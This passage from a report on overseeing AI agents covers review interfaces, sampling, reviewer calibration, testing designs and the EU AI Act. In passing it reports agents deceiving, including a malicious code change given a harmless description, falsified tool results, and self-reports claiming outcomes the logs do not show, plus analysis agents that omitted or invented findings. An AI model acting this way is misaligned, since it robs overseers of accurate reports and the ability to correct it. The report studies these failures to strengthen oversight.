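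Ranking also changes proportions. At one point during the July incident, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Among messages that a model had rated highly important, the share was around 90 per cent. Either figure could be useful, but a chart of the second would greatly exaggerate how much of the board concerned the attack unless its label mentioned the filter.

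### When a model chooses or summarises

When a model selects the material a reviewer sees, its mistakes limit what the reviewer can notice, because a reviewer can question a false sentence in a summary but not a transcript they were never shown. Patel and colleagues' screening of attribution graphs had this weakness.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about their dependence on analysis agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and other errors may have gone unnoticed.

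The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

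GPT-5.6 Sol powered these analysis agents and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

#### Reports that agents write about themselves

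In everyday work, the summary usually comes from the agent that did the job. In a study of programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final messages mentioned about one action in eleven. They also tested how much of the work a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model only the agent's report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They compared this list with the log, which held 355,942 tool calls across all sessions.

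The average score was 0.202 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and the median was 0.143. They conclude that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log. But the score depends heavily on length:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{actions that match}}{\text{actions listed from the report} + \text{actions in the log}}$$

The median report made four claims and the median session had 59 actions. If the model lists one action per claim and all four are correct, the score is 8 ÷ 63, or 0.127, so an honest report could score below the median. The same applies to the one-in-eleven figure, since the study matched each claim to at most one action, and four claims can cover at most 7 per cent of 59 actions. These numbers show that reports are short, but whether a report misleads depends on which actions it mentions and whether its claims are true.

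In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions. How much a report left out would therefore be little help to a manager deciding which runs to inspect.

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps, but in 38.7 per cent of sessions the report resembled the plan more closely than the log. This is a reason to be careful with a report that reads like a completed checklist, because it may leave out changes of plan that a reviewer often needs to know about.

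About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass". Readers often most need to check these claims, but an action log may not confirm them. One agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to change shared code), but its log showed that it had only inspected existing work.

### Checking what the selection left out

#### Random samples beside ranked ones

The strongest evidence for random sampling is the check that exposed the gaps in the first 285 transcripts. It worked because the sample came from the message board, which was separate from the transcripts. A random sample of the transcripts themselves would not have revealed the missing agents. A company could run a similar check by picking payments at random from its bank ledger and seeing whether each one appears in the assistant's record.

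Small samples are good at exposing large gaps and common problems. If a share *p* of runs has a problem and a reviewer inspects *n* runs at random, the chance of including at least one of them is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At least 7 per cent of the incident transcripts contained a falsified tool result. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of these 89 per cent of the time. If the problem affected one run in a thousand, a random sample of 100 would include an affected run less than 10 per cent of the time. The reviewer would also have to recognise the problem, which is hard when it occupies a few lines among millions of tokens.

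Reviewers therefore need targeted searches to find rare problems and random samples to find what those searches miss. An interface could show a few random items next to its top-ranked ones, label each kind and state how much of the record its selection covers. No study covered here tested whether this mixture helps reviewers catch more errors.

#### Links to the raw record

The messages made little sense alone, so Wijk and colleagues used links to trace them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts supplied the missing context and let them reconstruct how the work on the board developed. This is good evidence that links help determined investigators. Ordinary users may benefit less, since PaperTrail's links to evidence lowered people's trust in a model without changing how much of its text they kept.

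Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest, but did not build or test, an interface that links an agent's claims about actions to the tool calls that performed them, and its claims about outcomes to the actions that verified them. If an agent writes that all tests pass but the log contains no test run, the interface could mark the claim as unverified.

A link is also only as reliable as the record it leads to. In the July incident, resets of the agents' working environments erased some activity, and tampering left some false tool results in the transcripts. The falsified results investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. For important actions, a link should also lead to a record the agent cannot alter, such as the bank's own entry for a payment.

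#### A separate summariser

Using a different model to summarise an agent's work should reduce the risk that both models make the same mistakes. So far, there is more evidence that this is needed than that it helps. In the Hugging Face investigation, asking another agent built on the same model to review the misleading summary made the account worse.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a similar problem when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims against logs. On 99 claims fixed rules couldn't settle, the model found support for 66, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36. Of the 63 claims the person judged unsupported, the model accepted 37. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so the model may have favoured work by its own family, but it may equally be lenient towards any agent. The researchers planned to include an open model from another family but did not run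 that test.

Simple programs are a better choice where they can do the job. In the same study, fixed rules settled 45 per cent of the verdicts by methods such as searching the log for the file named in a claim. A program can also check account numbers against the supplier register, for example, without a summary or a ranking. Models and human reviewers could then handle the runs that such programs can't assess.

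## Testing whether an interface improves oversight

Suppose the company gives human reviewers the runs that its programs can't assess, and wants to show them a provenance graph of each run instead of the log. To find out whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph, the company has to plant errors and count how many they find. A demonstration would show only that the graph works, and a survey would show only whether reviewers like it.

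### Planning the test

The company should first write down the divergence it wants reviewers to catch, in terms that someone can check without the display. For example, "the assistant followed a stored instruction that no longer applies" is specific enough because the person who gave the instruction can say whether it still applies, while "problems with the agent" is too vague to check.

The company then needs runs with known answers. It can copy ordinary past runs, plant the error in some of the copies and replay them with a simulated payment tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases built in a similar way to study AI models that check other models' work. In one case, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The sound version recommends a suitable restaurant, and the faulty version recommends one that is too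 expensive. Both versions include the same customer reviews, so any difference in the checking model's verdicts must come from the recommendation.

Some sound runs should look odd, such as one that pays a merchant that really has just changed banks. Otherwise, reviewers could do well by flagging anything unusual. A few faulty runs should contain errors that the display doesn't reveal, to measure its blind spots.

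The test needs at least four conditions:

- the log that reviewers use now
- a plain-text table with the same information as the graph
- the graph
- an automated checker with no human reviewer.

Comparing the log with the table isolates the effect of the added information, and comparing the table with the graph isolates the effect of the visual layout. Comparing the reviewers' scores with the checker's shows whether the reviewers add anything.

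Each reviewer should get one display at random, or use all of them in random order with a different set of runs for each. The runs shown in each display should also vary between reviewers, so that the graph isn't tested only on easy runs. Reviewers shouldn't know how many runs are faulty.

The test also has to be large enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 70 per cent in the share of faulty runs caught, the company would need about 160 judgements of faulty runs per display. It would need more if each reviewer made several of them, because one reviewer's judgements wouldn't be independent. The runs should also come from a variety of tasks. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements, but from only 19 tasks, so the statistical analysis treats the task as the unit.

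For each display, the company would record six things:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Faulty runs that the reviewer rejects |
| Location | Rejected faulty runs in which the reviewer names the real fault |
| False alarms | Sound runs that the reviewer rejects |
| Time | Minutes per run, separately for faulty and sound runs |
| Confidence | A rating for each judgement, separately for right and wrong judgements |
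| Successful correction | Faulty runs that the reviewer puts right |

Testing whether reviewers can locate the fault matters because they might reject a faulty payment for an irrelevant reason, such as an untidy invoice. Correction needs to be measured separately because a reviewer might stop the payment but leave the clerk's outdated rule about saved notes in the assistant's memory.

### Measuring trust calibration

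Wang and colleagues define four ratios for the Graphionale experiment, which work for most reviewing tasks:

$$\text{over-trust} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{under-trust} = \frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{\text{all correct outputs}}$$

$$\text{appropriate trust} = \frac{\text{correct outputs accepted} + \text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

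$$\text{error correction} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs replaced with the right answer}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

Suppose a reviewer judges 30 payments, of which 10 are wrong. She rejects 7 of the wrong ones and finds the right account for 5 of those. She also rejects 4 of the 20 correct payments. Her over-trust is 3/10, or 30 per cent, and her under-trust is 4/20, or 20 per cent. Appropriate trust is (16 + 7)/30, or 77 per cent, and error correction is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

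Appropriate trust is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, *b*:

$$\text{appropriate trust} = 1 - \bigl[\,b \times \text{over-trust} + (1-b) \times \text{under-trust}\,\bigr]$$

If 1 per cent of payments are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking has an appropriate trust of 99 per cent, while the careful reviewer in the example would have about 80 per cent. The share of wrong answers can also reverse a comparison between displays. On verbal puzzles, Graphionale's graph reduced over-trust by 14.4 percentage points and may have raised under-trust by about 3. That is a net gain in appropriate trust of about 3 points when a third of the answers are wrong, but it would be a net loss of about 3 points if only 1 per cent were wrong. A test should therefore report over-trust and under-trust separately.

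### Sensitivity and response bias

A display can increase the number of errors people catch just by making them more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes this from a real improvement in their ability to tell faulty work from sound work. That ability is called sensitivity, or *d′*. The criterion, *c*, measures response bias, which is how readily someone raises an alarm. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

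$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,Z(H) + Z(F)\,]$$

*H* is the hit rate, the share of faulty runs the reviewer rejects, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs the reviewer rejects. *Z* converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, where 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative *c* means the reviewer is inclined to reject. Rates of 0 and 100 per cent have no finite *Z*, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of runs before calculating each rate.

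Suppose the company's test produces these results:

| | Faulty runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Graph | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 |

The graph seems better at exposing errors because reviewers who use it reject more runs, both faulty and sound. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty runs from sound ones, is the same as with the table. In a test where nine in ten runs were faulty, reviewers would be right 93 per cent of the time with the graph and 86 per cent with the table. If only one run in a hundred were faulty, they would be right 75 per cent of the time with the graph and 90 per cent with the table.

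Chen and colleagues found a shift like this in some AI checkers. Five models each had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendations. The accompanying description of how the assistant had supposedly reached each recommendation ranged from none to a detailed account in which it claimed to have verified every requirement. The evidence against each faulty recommendation was visible, and the models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors on average, whatever the description. But longer descriptions made some models reject sound recommendations more often. The worst model's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the rates for two Claude Opus models hardly changed. A test that counted only the errors caught would have missed the increase in false alarms.

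Many of the false alarms occurred because a model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name sharply reduced them. The company should therefore give its automated checker the same labelled information as its human reviewers, or the comparison will make the checker look worse than it is. None of the errors in the experiment were hidden, so it doesn't show how well these models find hidden errors.

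Benk and Miller asked 290 participants whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but their accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly from those of people working alone. Another kind of help let people explore the evidence without a recommendation. They needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

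Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds did not differ from those of other participants. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the participants were members of the public who each made only 20 decisions. Still, a company could reasonably test whether its reviewers judge differently when the assistant's claim of success appears at the top of the screen.

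### What a laboratory result means when errors are rare

Suppose that reviewers catch 85 per cent of faulty runs and wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound ones. This sounds like a reliable check. Now suppose that the assistant completes 10,000 runs, of which 1 per cent are faulty:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Sound | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,075 | 8,925 | 10,000 |

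Only 85 of the 1,075 flagged runs are faulty, or 7.9 per cent. The general formula, with *b* again as the share of runs that are faulty, is:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{b \times H}{b \times H + (1-b) \times F}$$

Most experiments contain far more errors than this, because a participant can judge only a few cases in an hour. The next table applies the same invented rates, 85 and 10 per cent, to the mixes used in three experiments:

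| Share of cases that are faulty | Example | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | iGraph's maths problems | 99% |
| 50% | The last Magentic-UI study | 89% |
| 33% | Graphionale's puzzles | 81% |
| 1% | The company's payments | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | A more reliable assistant | 0.8% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. In the laboratory, a flag nearly always means a real error, so the company could act on it immediately. In use, more than nine in ten flags would be false, and acting on every flag would delay 990 legitimate payments. Investigating all 1,075 flags at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours.

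The review would still be useful, because only 15 of the 8,925 payments that reviewers approved would be faulty, or about 0.17 per cent, down from 1 per cent. But false alarms matter much more here than they would seem to in an experiment. Catching every faulty payment would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9.2 per cent, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 14.7 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.9 per cent.

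A second review of the flagged runs, with the same rates, would confirm 72 of the 85 faulty runs and 99 of the 990 sound ones. This would raise the share of correct flags to 42 per cent, but 28 faulty runs would get through instead of 15. These figures assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same display.

The 85 per cent figure itself may not hold outside the laboratory. A reviewer who has just approved 99 sound payments has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may check it less carefully.

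### Common faults in existing tests

Many tests are too small to support a conclusion about detection. In the last of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Even if the 24 judgements were independent, the true detection rate for each display could be from about 35 to 72 per cent. A display could therefore have improved detection considerably without the improvement appearing in the results.

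Other tests, including those of AgentGUI and Graphectory Viewer, measure how well people look things up, which is easier than detection. The Graphionale experiment showed that ratings can't replace a test of detection either. A company can collect ratings to learn whether people will use a display, but shouldn't treat them as evidence of accuracy.

Experiments also make people more alert than they would be at work, and some pay participants for finding errors. Graphionale's experiment paid a bonus of $0.20 for each correct answer, and $0.70 on two questions where the AI was wrong. An employee with a long queue of payments to review may instead have an incentive to overlook errors, because every rejection creates more work.

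Few of the tests last long enough to measure vigilance. Graphionale's sessions took an average of 47 minutes. Developers used MemoSync for a week, but nobody counted the errors they missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task and lists limits on attention, motivation and training as reasons people may miss warning signs. A short experiment is unlikely to show how these limits develop over weeks of routine work.

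The company could follow its laboratory test with a longer one in the reviewers' normal queue. If ten reviewers each received one simulated faulty run each working day for eight weeks, the company could compare 50 cases from the first week with 50 from the last, which is enough to reveal a large fall in the share of faults they catch, but not a small one. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not which runs are simulated.

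### Does adding a person improve on the AI alone?

The automated checker belongs in the comparison because a person and an AI system together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data from 420 of them. Both analyses report Hedges' *g*, as the last Magentic-UI study did:

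| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of results behind this figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of results behind this figure | 370 | 171 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. People did better with AI than alone, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, did better than the two together.

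One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows how this can happen. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people sometimes overruled the AI when they shouldn't have. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The wider results fit this explanation. Combinations beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task (*g* = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

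The company's reviewers may therefore add little, or do harm, on errors that a checker finds more reliably than they do. They are more likely to help where they have information the checker lacks, such as why the clerk gave the March instruction. The newer analysis supports dividing the work this way, since people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

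The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, showing people explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but this too is only a correlation across experiments.

Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average is a good forecast for any one interface. Few of the tasks studied resembled the review of an agent's long run. The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. The 2026 analysis is more current, but its agents may have missed papers or misread figures, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. It also has no results on long-term effects, such as whether people lose skills. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be well worth having if they stop one disastrous payment.

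### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for logs and human oversight in "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. This group would probably include an assistant that screens job applicants but not one that pays suppliers.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after release and monitor its operation in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article lists minimum contents, including the times of each use and the names of the people who verified the results. It doesn't specify which events other systems must log, and it doesn't require graphs.

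The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
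- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on automated output. The AI Act requires the system's provider to enable awareness of this bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer sets each reviewer's daily caseload.

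These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

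European standards bodies are still working out how organisations can demonstrate compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a draft standard on logging, which went out for comment in May. The draft on human oversight, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) presents in English, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The separate clause on testing is promising because it distinguishes knowing about the bias from resisting it. Both drafts may change.

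### Why a dashboard isn't proof of oversight

An auditor could check much of Article 14 with a list: reviewers have been trained, the screen carries a warning about automation bias, and there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation could pass such a check without effective oversight. They also describe observing whether reviewers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Because this is expensive and results from one setting may not apply to another, they suggest combining the two methods. A company might use the list for every system and run experiments where the list leaves doubt or an error would be serious.

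A dashboard can supply only part of what a reviewer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the supplier case, causal power means the reviewer can stop a payment before the money leaves the bank. Epistemic access means she can find out what the assistant did and what was wrong with it. Self-control means she is alert enough to act on her own judgement, and fitting intentions mean she is trying to catch errors, not just to empty the queue.

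A provenance graph mainly improves epistemic access, and only if the reviewer understands it. It would help little if payments went out before she saw them, or if her manager discouraged her from delaying any. Because the same graph could work well in one office and fail in another, the test should involve the people who will do the reviewing, with the authority and workload they will have on the job.

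Usage records don't establish whether an interface improves oversight either. A reviewer whose log shows that she opened the graph and clicked "approve" on 500 payments may have checked each one carefully or none at all. Planted errors would help distinguish these cases. The results of such tests also go out of date, because a new model may make different mistakes and new staff may judge them differently. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests, but it would be sensible to do so after a major update to the assistant or a change of reviewers.
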